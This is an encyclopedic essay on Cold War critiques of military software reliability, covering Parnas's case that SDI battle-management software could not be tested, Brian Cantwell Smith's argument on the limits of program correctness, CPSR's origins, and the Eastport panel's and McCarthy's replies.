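# The legacy of Cold War computer reliability critiques in autonomous weapons and AI safety debates

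## What the critics of the 1980s were arguing about

The computer reliability critiques of the Cold War are arguments, mostly by American computer scientists of the 1980s, about military software that would have to work the first time anyone used it in earnest. The critics held that engineers could not adequately test such software beforehand, and that it left people too little time to judge whether its output was right. They aimed mainly at two programmes that the United States government began in 1983: the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned defence against nuclear missiles, and the Strategic Computing Initiative, an effort to build machine intelligence for the armed forces. Similar arguments have since appeared in writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and in the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once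 activated. How much the later writers took from the earlier ones is less clear than the similarity suggests.

### Two programmes

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as "Star Wars", in March 1983 to eliminate the threat from strategic nuclear missiles. Sensors and weapons, some of them in space, would find Soviet missiles in flight and destroy them. Battle-management software would connect the sensors to the weapons, tracking targets, assigning weapons to them and judging the results during an attack. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of the critics' main organisation, reports estimates from the time of 400 to 800 billion dollars; the programme cost 22 billion over eight years. Jon Jacky, who criticised the project in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, recalls it in *Against artificial intelligence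 in weapons* (revised 2023) as a proposal that received enormous attention but that nobody ever built.

Strategic Computing was a separate and much smaller programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Strategic Computing* (1983), the programme's published plan, projected spending of about 600 million dollars in the first five years. DARPA chose three applications to spur the research: a land vehicle that would drive itself across open country, a "pilot's associate" that would handle routine tasks for a combat pilot and respond to speech, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier group that would rank possible courses of action for the commander.

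All three were far beyond the computers of the day. The vehicle was to travel up to 50 kilometres at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, on missions that might include reconnaissance, resupply and weapons delivery. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would require about 6,500 rules and a computer that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second. A later report in *Time* described a $900,000 prototype that confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections.

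DARPA justified the effort by pointing to a weakness in the armed forces' existing computers. In a recent conflict, according to the plan, one side relied on a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and learned to defeat it by sending aircraft over the horizon in groups of four, which then split up in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The remedy was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not make the change themselves, and even a crash effort by programmers at home took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could cope with the unexpected. It placed much of its hope in expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's know-how as written rules.

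The plan also described missile defence much as the critics did. DARPA called it "an extremely stressing example" because the systems would have to react so fast that people would probably need to rely almost completely on automation, while the events the automation had to interpret would be complex and very hard to predict.

### The message at Xerox PARC

The opposition began before either programme existed. Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), had started his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, and later helped to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Both projects were defence-funded, but he had left his previous employer partly because its work was becoming more military. In October 1981 he sent a message around PARC's internal network about the danger of nuclear war. In his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages*, written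 early in George W. Bush's presidency, he says that statements by Alexander Haig provoked the message, though he misremembers Haig, the secretary of state, as secretary of defense.

In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2016), Ornstein recalled that his colleagues did not discuss politics at work. Many told him he had no business raising it there, and some replied that the country had to be strong. Others agreed with him and began to meet. Researchers from nearby Stanford joined them, and in the summer of 1982 the group settled on the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It registered as a non-profit organisation in early 1983, with guidelines that limited it mainly to education and ruled out lobbying for particular laws. SDI and Strategic Computing, both announced that year, gave the group specific programmes to examine.

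Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility disagreed about how to object to the military use of computing. According to Finn and DuPont, Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, often led internal discussions of whether to call it wrong or only technically unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, especially those about the limits of computing. In an early public statement, the group took his approach and argued that computer failure or human error, alone or together, "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war".

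A moral objection to a weapon holds whatever engineers achieve, but computer scientists have no special authority to make it, and it may not persuade people who think differently about war. Their training does count on the question of whether a weapon will work, and a technical argument can also persuade people who have no objection to missile defence as such. David Parnas, who resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 and whose essays CPSR circulated, did not share all of the group's objections. However, a technical argument may weaken with every improvement in the technology, unless the critic can show that the limit is permanent.

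In practice, the leaders of CPSR combined the engineering argument with the moral one. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. Finn and DuPont quote its central premise, which is about engineering: "like all computer systems, artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". From this the three drew the moral conclusion that nobody should use such systems for decisions whose consequences might be devastating. DARPA agreed that existing computers failed when something unforeseen happened, but took this as the reason to build AI, whereas Ornstein, Smith and Suchman expected AI to have the same fault.

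Many of the critics' colleagues were unpersuaded. Strategic Computing had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC, who saw it as a chance to change their field for a generation. Ornstein remembered rifts between colleagues over SDI and thought money and hard engineering problems had drawn some of them in. CPSR's members also had something to lose, since military funding dominated their discipline, and one major conference refused the group a booth. Finn and DuPont argue that this willingness to forgo contracts gave the critics credibility, which is a fair point about their sincerity but doesn't bear on whether they were right about the software.

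### The vocabulary of the dispute

Much of the argument depended on a few engineering terms. A bug is a mistake in a program or in the data it uses. Ornstein described one from his ARPANET years to the Computer History Museum. A computer tested telephone lines by dialling the terminals at the other end. Engineers listened in to find out why one line never worked, and discovered that the computer had been repeatedly calling a man at home because its table of numbers mistakenly included his.

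A specification states what a system has to do. A supermarket might order a door that opens whenever a person more than a metre tall comes within two metres of it. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification. An engineer sends people of various heights towards the door from every side and confirms that it opens for all those above a metre. Validation checks whether the specification suits the situation, and this specification fails because a toddler who has run ahead of her parents will walk into the glass.

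Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) about this gap for a congress of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest. Computer scientists were then learning to prove mathematically that larger and larger programs were "correct". *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) recounts how an American warning system mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack in 1960. Smith asked how much such a proof would have helped that system. The proof, a form of verification, compares a program with its specification, so it would not reveal that nobody had thought to mention the moon in the specification. Smith concluded that even a program with a valid proof may not do what its makers intend.

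A realistic trial is a test under the conditions of actual use, including an enemy who adapts. A football team that practises free kicks against its own reserves gets its realistic trial in a match, against opponents who have studied the team. The radar in DARPA's story had its realistic trial in combat.

Two further terms describe a person's role in an automatic system. A system has a human in the loop if it acts only after a person approves, as when a bank holds a large payment until the customer confirms it by telephone. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as a driver does with cruise control. Such supervision is of little use unless the supervisor has time to notice a mistake and react. DARPA's carrier system had a human in the loop, since the commander would choose among the options on the screen. For missile defence, DARPA expected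 events to move too fast for much human involvement of either kind.

The last distinction is between programmed and machine-learned systems. To filter junk email, a programmer can write a rule that sets aside any message containing the words "lottery winner". Alternatively, the programmer can give a computer many thousands of messages that people have already sorted into junk and ordinary mail, and have it adjust itself until its sorting matches theirs. Anyone can read the written rule, but the trained filter's behaviour comes from the examples, and it may contain no readable rule. The expert systems at the centre of DARPA's plan were programmed, and DARPA saw it as a merit that they could "explain" how they had reached a decision. The plan also included learning from experience, mostly as a later goal. The critics of the 1980s were therefore writing mainly about software in which people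 had written every rule, which matters when applying their conclusions to today's trained systems.

### Three claims and the problem of tracing them

The critics repeatedly made three claims. The first was that the software was too large and complex for tests to show it could be trusted before its first real use. The second was that realistic trials were impossible, because no government can stage a full nuclear attack with an enemy trying to defeat the defence. The third was that human judgment must remain part of the decision to use force.

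The claim about testing is separate from the claim about trials. Better methods or faster computers might make a program much easier to test, but they would not make it possible to rehearse with the real enemy. Even a program without bugs would first face that enemy in actual combat.

The claim about human judgment can be based on either position in CPSR's internal dispute. In his memoir, Ornstein made the technical argument that the need for a rapid response forced people to rely on complex and therefore untrustworthy computers for launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. A trustworthy computer would remove that objection, but it would not satisfy someone who believes a person should answer for any decision to kill. DARPA also saw a role for human judgment. It predicted that intelligent machines would free people to set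 objectives and "to render judgments", and it acknowledged that commanders were worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war. The critics and DARPA disagreed largely about whether people would have enough time, and good enough information, for their judgment to matter.

All three claims are general enough for people to reach independently, so finding one in a 1985 text and again in a 2015 text does not show that the later author got it from the earlier one. Showing influence requires evidence of a connection, such as a citation, a person who took part in both debates, or an institution that carried the work forward.

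CPSR's debt to Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organisation that dates from the 1960s, is a good example of direct influence. Finn and DuPont cite an exchange of August 1982 about what made the physicians effective, and Ornstein confirmed that CPSR had borrowed their structure. He thought this may have been a mistake, because doctors live everywhere and computer researchers clustered in a few cities. It is less clear whether Smith influenced Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety. In a blog post, egdaylight compares Smith's 1985 paper with a much later column in which Leveson writes that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models", an idea very close to Smith's. But the similarity alone doesn't show that she took the idea from him. She also writes in the column that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements,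 and she could have come to the same view by studying accidents.

Participants' own recollections also need checking. *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, the Public Sphere Project notice that announced the organisation's end in 2013, says CPSR was launched in 1981 to oppose the Strategic Computing Initiative. Stanford University Libraries' guide to the *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* also dates the first discussion group to October 1981, but DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing is dated 28 October 1983, two years later.

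## 1983–1985: The case that missile-defence software could not be tested

David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and a consultant to the US Navy, made the most detailed version of the argument about testing. He had spent more than 20 years on software engineering research. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran SDI, asked him and eight other scientists to advise it on computing for battle management at $1,000 a day. He attended the panel's first meeting, thought the problem over and resigned on 28 June 1985. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported the resignation in *The New York Times* two weeks later. The argument was already in circulation by then. Jacky believes that his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain that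 software would be a serious problem for SDI.

Parnas submitted eight short essays with his letter of resignation, and *American Scientist* published them that autumn. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that he had not objected to earlier defence work and that his conclusions came from the engineering alone. In the last essay, he reported that several people had told him they knew nobody could build the software but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He replied that the SDIO was too busy promoting the programme to judge research, and that every member of the panel stood to profit if it continued. The prospect of profit may help explain why other experts stayed, but it is not evidence about the software, which he discussed in the other seven essays.

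### Why passing one test proves so little

Parnas first asked why software was so much less reliable than the products of older kinds of engineering. He started from the difference between continuous and discrete systems. An amplifier is continuous because, within its normal operating range, a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who has measured it at two volumes therefore knows roughly how it will behave at every volume in between. Physical things can fail suddenly, as when a beam buckles, but engineers can usually calculate the limits and stay well within them.

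A program moves between discrete states, so similar inputs are not guaranteed to produce similar results. If a programmer has set aside enough memory to track 1,000 objects, the program may track 1,000 perfectly and then write the details of the 1,001st over the data used to aim the weapons. Tests with 1,000 or fewer objects would not reveal the fault, no matter how many succeeded.

Engineers once tested every state of a discrete system, which was possible while the states were few. Computer hardware now has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers assemble it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely. Programmers seldom have a good reason to build software from identical copies, so they cannot test it this way. Parnas called this "a fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology".

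If a program's behaviour depends on 50 independent yes/no conditions, such as whether a particular sensor is working or whether a target has passed a certain height, those conditions can combine in 2^50 ways, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A computer running a million tests a second would need about 36 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in 13 days, but ten more conditions would bring the time back to about 36 years.

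Nobody tests large software in this way, and the figure is too high for a program that divides into parts that do not affect one another. Five such parts with ten conditions each have only 5,120 cases in total. Parnas strongly advocated dividing programs into modules, but he found that the modules of real systems interact and that programmers cannot fully grasp all the conditions that result.

Testers can also run a random sample of cases. If 3,000 all pass, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the program fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, but only if they drew the sample from the conditions the program will meet in use. The argument from discrete states therefore proves only that errors may remain after any practical amount of testing. It applies equally to banking software, which people trust with good reason. To show that missile defence was a worse case, Parnas had to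 consider how and when its software would run.

### Six properties of the battle-management software

In his second essay, Parnas listed six properties of the software that SDI would need and drew a consequence from each. The first concerned the targets. Software that aims weapons has to be written with assumptions about what the enemy will fire. These assumptions determine how the program recognises a missile, how often it takes a reading and which signals it discards as noise. The program would also have to tell warheads from decoys without reliable knowledge of either. The Soviet Union could keep the characteristics of its weapons and decoys secret, or change some of them on the day of battle, and Parnas expected this to cause "subtle but fatal errors in the software".

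An attacker might also jam the channels over which the computers would exchange data with sensors and weapons, and might destroy some of the computers. Engineers can write programs that keep running after a part fails, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions.

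The third property is that SDI's software could not be tested realistically. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flight tests that can approximate battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat. According to Parnas, no one had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions.

His fourth property is the lack of time for repairs. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through corrections made in the field. Programmers used to travel by helicopter to Navy ships to correct software, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. He told Mohr that a missile attack might last only 30 minutes, which would leave little opportunity for any human intervention and no time to find a fault, correct it and restart the system.

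The fifth property is strict deadlines. To be sure of meeting them, programmers generally work out the heaviest load in advance and build a schedule for it into the program. Nobody could predict the worst case for missile defence, because the load would depend on the number and type of targets, and the available computing power would depend on what the enemy had already destroyed.

The last property is large size combined with constant change. Battle-management software would have to connect the programs of many sensors and weapons, most of them large themselves, and other teams would keep changing those programs independently after deployment. All experience suggested that difficulties grew with a system's size and the number of connections between its parts.

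Many military software systems are large, change constantly and must meet strict deadlines, and engineers cope with these difficulties through testing and repair. SDI differed because its builders would not know the targets, could not hold a realistic trial and would have no time for repairs during the battle. Unpredictable damage was only partly distinctive, since other military systems also have to survive attack, though seldom with so little warning of which parts will be left.

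Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the dispute, tests this claim to uniqueness by comparing SDI with a chess program, a telephone exchange, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet. He checks each for six complications: deadlines, raw sensor data, poor viewing conditions, an opponent who tries to fool the system, an opponent who also chooses the starting conditions, and the need to coordinate many computers. Only SDI has all six. The fighter jet comes closest, but the armed forces use such weapons many times and can correct the software after early failures. When a supporter of SDI cited the shuttle at a debate in 1985, Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, whereas the president could not telephone the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

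Bowyer also records that Parnas said his argument did not depend on the size of the software. The argument is therefore harder to answer by simplifying the design, because programmers writing a smaller program would still have had to guess what the enemy would do.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might work perfectly at its first use, but the government that owned it would have no sound reason to count on that. This was a grave defect because Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and a government that cannot rely on its defence has to keep planning as though the missiles will get through. A less ambitious defence would need less confidence. According to Bowyer, Donald Rumsfeld argued as secretary of defense in 2001 that even a missile defence that did not work properly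 would make an adversary think twice.

If Parnas was right about the trial, the repairs and the targets, his conclusion about confidence follows fairly closely, although people may disagree about how much confidence is enough. He suggested the confidence of a driver who turns the key and expects the car to start. Elsewhere in the essays he relied on experience to endorse the stronger view that nobody could build such a system at all. Mohr quotes Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who took the same lesson from the history of software: "no program works the first time." That history makes failure at first use likely and planning on an exception reckless, but it does not prove that an exception is impossible.

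### The methods that might have helped

Four of the remaining essays discussed possible improvements to programming methods, and a fifth discussed the shortcomings of conventional ones. Parnas wrote that most programmers decide what the computer should do first, then what it should do next, and so on to the end. This works for small problems, but once a program has branches and loops, the programmer has to remember every route by which the computer could have reached a given point. When several computers run at once, there is no longer a single sequence to follow. Programmers therefore depend on trial and error, and managers release software once new errors turn up at an acceptably low rate. Parnas thought this was an inadequate way to build large systems that had to be reliable when first used.

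Parnas had spent years on an alternative. In 1977 two Navy research establishments asked him to build a second version of an existing Navy program using the methods that academics recommended, so that they could compare the two. He and his colleagues wrote complete statements of requirements, divided the program into modules and specified each module precisely. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. It showed that programmers could use much of what academics proposed, and that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. It also showed that good design depended heavily on having built something similar before. The team had unexpected trouble even with a module for the shape of the earth, because nobody had designed one like it.

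There was no earlier SDI to learn from. Parnas thought he understood software engineering as well as anyone, and he wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. He did not expect 20 years of research to change this. A breakthrough in programming could have proved that forecast wrong, but it would not have made a realistic trial possible.

Parnas noted that people used the term "artificial intelligence" for any program that solved a problem previously requiring human intelligence, and also for the rule-based technique behind the expert systems in DARPA's plan. He had seen outstanding work of the first kind, but no common method that he could apply to missile defence. He considered the rule-based technique dangerous because the rules that experts gave were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers then added a new rule for each case the old ones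 did not cover, until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also doubted that there were any experts to copy, since he knew of no one who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

Parnas put statistical speech recognition in a different category from rule-based programs, and he said little in 1985 about systems that learn from data.

Automatic programming was the hope that people would state what they wanted and a computer would write the program. Parnas traced the phrase to a 1940s paper, where it meant typing a short code and having the machine punch the right holes in a paper tape. Since then, he argued, it had always been a flattering name for a more convenient programming language than programmers had at the time. Better languages did reduce errors, but someone still had to write down what the software should do, and for SDI nobody had the information to write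 a trustworthy description.

Mathematical proof also required a specification that SDI lacked, and it faced several practical obstacles. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and performed neat mathematical tasks, while Smith cited a Pentagon study's estimate of at least 10 million lines for SDI. Parnas had come across only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. Even mathematicians publish proofs with mistakes in them, and a proof about SDI would be long, complicated and probably unread by anyone except its author. Computers might eventually overcome these difficulties of scale, but they could not supply the missing specification, and Parnas wrote that without it he did not know what a proof would mean even if he had one.

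### What a proof leaves out

Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* centres on the problem of specification. It concerns every use of computers, and missile defence is one of many cases. The Budapest congress opened on the day Parnas resigned, so probably neither man drew on the other's finished text.

Smith drew a diagram with a program on one side, the world on the other and a model between them. The model is the simplified picture of the world that the designers start with. Designers of traffic lights, for example, may represent a vehicle as a quantity of metal above a detector in the road. This works well enough for cars, but a bicycle may contain too little metal to change the light. Every model omits something, because a complete description would be too complicated to use. A computer works with the model, but its actions affect the world. A proof of correctness covers only the relation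 between the program and the model, and Smith knew of no theory about the relation between the model and the world.

Smith used simple arithmetic to show how a program can meet its specification and still not do what was intended. A programmer wants a program that finds two numbers whose product is a given number. She writes it, proves that it meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 times 14 is 14, but she forgot to rule out 1. When she changes the specification to exclude it, the next version may return −1 and −14. Smith argued that such mistakes are hard to avoid even in a tiny problem with no enemy. As in this example, people usually catch them by running the program and looking at the answer.

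Real objects are harder to specify than numbers. Smith imagined a company ordering a refrigerator. The contract might specify the temperature, volume, cost and power consumption, but it would probably not forbid the refrigerator from flinging projectiles when someone opens the door. A human supplier fills such gaps with common sense, which the programs of the time did not have. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say that program proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree.

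The diagram also applies to computer simulation, the obvious substitute for a realistic trial. Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who received Parnas's letter, told Mohr that simulation could provide a "realistic testing program". The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* defended the idea by arguing that a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, and so has to treat every simulation as real. That is true, but it does not answer Smith. People build a simulator from a model, so a simulated attack tests the program only against what the model includes. If the designers of the 1960 warning system had tested it with their own simulator, the simulator would probably have omitted the moonrise too.

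Simulation can still reveal ordinary bugs and show whether the computers keep up with a heavy load. Engineers can also check parts of a model against reality, for instance by pointing sensors at test missiles. But they have no comparable way to check assumptions about what an enemy will do to defeat the system, and a wrong assumption would affect every simulated battle.

Smith argued convincingly that no proof can guarantee that a system will do what its makers want. That alone would be an objection to almost all computing, including the systems that help to land aircraft. To apply the point to SDI, he asked why people accept any program. Usually, he wrote, it is because the program has worked fairly reliably in its intended setting for a long time, during which they expected some failures and could tolerate them. A missile defence would have no such period, so this part of his argument depends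 on the same fact as Parnas's third property. Smith could not use logic to show how likely the model was to be wrong in a way that mattered. An enemy looking for such errors would have made it more likely that one was found.

### Machines for the unexpected

Smith had already made part of this case against a different programme, Strategic Computing. He, Ornstein and Suchman published a critique of it in the *Bulletin* in 1984, and in 1985 *Computers and People* reprinted a version they had prepared for computer scientists. In that version, they compared their field, then about 25 years old, with atomic physics, which was about the same age when it produced the bomb in the 1940s. They also noted that DARPA meant to tie research funding closely to military needs.

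Strategic Computing raised a different problem from SDI, because DARPA promised computers that could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman pointed to this promise and to DARPA's invitation to imagine completely autonomous vehicles on reconnaissance and attack missions. They argued that every computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. If machines could adapt as DARPA promised, engineers would not have to foresee every situation, and much of the difficulty with specifications would disappear.

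This is hard to dispute as a general statement, but it does not show where the limits lie. A program that learned from experience might cope with far more situations than one following fixed rules, and a human commander has limits too. The three authors could still reasonably conclude that war would sooner or later produce a situation outside any given machine's range. Their moral conclusion also depended on how much harm a single mistake could do. Some of the obstacles were temporary. Smith cited a Defense Science Board task force that estimated a billionfold gap in computing power between laboratory demonstrations and successful military applications, which better hardware could narrow.

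According to the summary in *Computers and People*, the article argued that DARPA wanted computers to make reliable decisions in situations where neither people nor machines could be reliable. Smith returned to the point in 1985. He wrote that people should be uneasy about any plan to let either a computer or a person decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, because both would be reasoning from an incomplete model. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

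## 1985–1990: The official replies

The panel continued after Parnas left. Chaired by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, it met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and became known as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985*, dated December 1985, is probably the fullest technical defence of SDI's software. The group's members thanked Parnas for his help and accepted much of what he had said. They wrote that software of this size would always contain errors, and they expected no breakthrough that would make it possible to write ten million error-free lines. They also told the SDIO not to expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program proofs to be enough. They still concluded that the software could be built with technology that engineers could develop in the next several years.

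The panel was more hopeful than Parnas because it thought the SDIO could choose an easier problem. In an earlier government study, James Fletcher's team had warned against designing the sensors and weapons first and adding the software afterwards. The contractors who briefed the panel had done that, and they expected battle management to take less than five per cent of the budget. The panel judged their designs infeasible because the software would be too sophisticated to write and too hard to test. The official experts therefore largely agreed with the critics about the designs that contractors had put forward by 1985. The SDIO accepted the warning. In a covering memorandum of February 1986, it described battle management as potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to delay everything else.

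### Parts that engineers could test separately

The panel proposed to organise the defence like an army, in which a general does not direct every soldier. A few satellites above a launch area would form a battle group, exchange detailed sensor readings perhaps every hundredth of a second and choose their own targets. They would send only a summary to higher levels of command, which might update their picture once a second. This would work because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so a battle group does not immediately need details of events thousands of kilometres away and can be told of them before they matter.

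Satellites that choose targets independently will sometimes fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, this duplication raised the number of shots needed during the missiles' launch phase by about 20 per cent, from 1,000 with perfect coordination to 1,200. The panel thought the extra weapons were worth the money, because tightly coordinated software might not work however much was spent on it.

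The main benefit was in testing. The panel conceded that "short of a war, there can never be a full-scale test" of the defence, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 missiles hit their targets in test flights, planners assume that about 80 out of 100 will do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test one thoroughly and infer how the whole defence would perform.

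This is a serious answer to Parnas's point about the number of cases to test, since a program divided into truly separate parts has far fewer. But the separation could not be complete, because the defence would have to decide which warheads to attack first while they were coasting through space, so that too many did not get through to any one area. The panel considered this worth doing and admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

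Parts that never exchange a message can also fail together if they have the same flaw. *RISKS*, an email digest about the hazards of computing, carried an exchange on this point before the panel had reported. Martin Moore had calculated the risks of an SDI defence of 100 platforms as though each platform failed independently. Herbert Lin, the MIT researcher, objected that one failure would make others more likely. In *RISKS-1.10*, Moore agreed and gave the example of an enemy who finds a new way to hide missiles from the sensors (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985).

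Widespread failure is much more likely when platforms share a flaw than when they fail independently. If each of 100 platforms has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, about 90 will work, and the chance that fewer than 80 do is below one in a thousand. Moore then supposed that a flaw had disabled one platform and had a 70 per cent chance of disabling each of the others. On that assumption, there was only an even chance that 30 or more would respond correctly. He did not know how common such shared flaws would be, and would not have found out by testing a single platform.

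The panel's remedy was to have different manufacturers supply different hardware and software, so that they would be unlikely to repeat one another's errors. It also asked for research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the remedy. Even if they did not, every team would work from the same intelligence about Soviet weapons and could repeat its errors. The comparison with nuclear missiles fails for a similar reason. A missile has to reach a fixed point on a map, which test flights can imitate fairly well, whereas a battle group has to recognise whatever the enemy decides to send.

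### Simulation in place of a war

The panel proposed using simulation for everything that engineers could not test in parts. It wrote that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing if the SDIO carried it out with unprecedented thoroughness. It wanted several simulators, outside researchers to check them, and "red teams" to invent attacks. Once the satellites were in orbit, operators would keep feeding them simulated data to see whether the real equipment responded properly.

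These proposals went well beyond the claim that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one, and a good red team might have thought of tricks that the designers had missed. But the proposals did not resolve Smith's objection about what a model leaves out. The panel hoped that comparing the simulators would reveal errors, but it also recommended that they all use the same abstractions and models so that similar inputs would give similar results. If they all left out the moon, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

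### The debate at MIT

In autumn 1985, CPSR sponsored a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, spoke against SDI. Cohen and Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology, who both served on the Eastport panel, spoke for it. Jacky attended the debate and reported on it for CPSR's newsletter.

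Michael Dertouzos, the moderator, began with an overview of the system. When he said that planners expected it to maintain "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed. Keeping identical, up-to-date records on many scattered computers is very hard, and harder still during a nuclear attack. Seitz's panel had dropped this requirement, since battle groups that worked independently would not need a complete record of every target.

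Seitz argued that engineers understood hierarchies well, that a chain of command suited both the flow of information and the physical layout of the satellites, and that it would divide the software naturally into modules. Because modules are easier to write and test, he argued, reliable software was possible. Bowyer, who built a university course around recordings of the debate, summarises it as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He concludes that Seitz did not really explain how to test whether the finished system met its requirements.

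Bowyer's verdict is fair to the speech but slightly too harsh on the panel, whose written report did explain how to test the parts. But neither Seitz nor the panel explained how a test could show that the requirements were right.

### McCarthy and the laws of computer science

John McCarthy of Stanford made a more general defence. He was a founder of artificial intelligence research and had devised some of the main methods for proving that programs meet their specifications. His *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy 1985) is a file dated 28 July, a month after Parnas resigned, in which he drafted a statement in the name of an unspecified "we". The file contains several overlapping versions, the addresses of Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson, and revisions that Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of SDI, seems to have suggested. McCarthy was clearly the main author,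 but some of the wording may be other people's.

The draft soon became a personal letter, and the version of 31 July carried only McCarthy's name (McCarthy, 1985). In September he told readers of *RISKS* that he had written to three congressmen at Jastrow's suggestion. He was still drafting a joint statement in December, but there is no sign that one ever appeared in print. He made the central claim publicly at a press conference during an AI meeting, where journalists asked only one question about it.

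McCarthy argued that no law of computer science prevents people from making a program reliable, even one they cannot test in wartime. He thought that "a determined effort by first class people" had an excellent chance of success. They would use computer-checked proofs and simulated environments more demanding than the real one. He also said that "where there is a will to fail, obstacles can always be found," and accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause.

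Some critics of SDI had invited rebuttal by overstating their case. A report in *Science* quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston as saying that nobody in the foreseeable future would write anything like ten million correct lines of code. In *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy (1985) correctly replied that no theorem supports this. But Parnas's better argument was about whether anyone could be confident in the software, since a program can be correct without anyone having good reason to believe it is. The proofs McCarthy hoped for would also need a trustworthy specification, which SDI lacked.

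The defenders disagreed about whether to rely on new research. McCarthy expected new methods of verification to develop alongside the weapons. The Eastport Study Group warned the SDIO never to take on an arbitrarily difficult program in the hope of a timely breakthrough. Frederick Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, saw no reason why existing methods would not be enough. His opinion deserves weight, but the panel had observed that such predictions are fairly accurate only when the expert has built something quite similar. Nobody had built such a system, which counts against both Brooks's confidence and Parnas's stronger claim that the system was impossible.

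McCarthy noticed that both sides lacked evidence. In a later *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy (1985) proposed a survey of large civilian and military systems to find out how many failures, delays and cost overruns were due to software. His impression, which he admitted came "merely" from reading newspapers, was that hardware caused most of them. Two years later, in *sdi debate*, McCarthy (1987) noted that somebody could study the question objectively but neither side seemed inclined to.

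### The telephone network

The defenders' favourite example of a large system that already worked was the American telephone network. In his letter, McCarthy wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, while SDI was projected to have six to ten million lines and about 4,500 interconnections. He wrote that the program had never been through a "battle" but had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. His draft from three days earlier gave the same program only about ten million lines, so his figures may be unreliable.

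Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had better credentials on this subject. He appeared with Cohen and Parnas before a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 and testified that the network was "more reliable than its individual components" (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). When one switch fails, others can carry its calls, which supports the Eastport panel's view that a large system can tolerate errors.

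Parnas replied that people had used the telephone system extensively and that it didn't have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail. Engineers can correct the network's software within days of seeing calls go astray, and the network is reliable partly because of many such corrections. Parnas also told the senators that his criticisms applied equally to centralised and decentralised designs.

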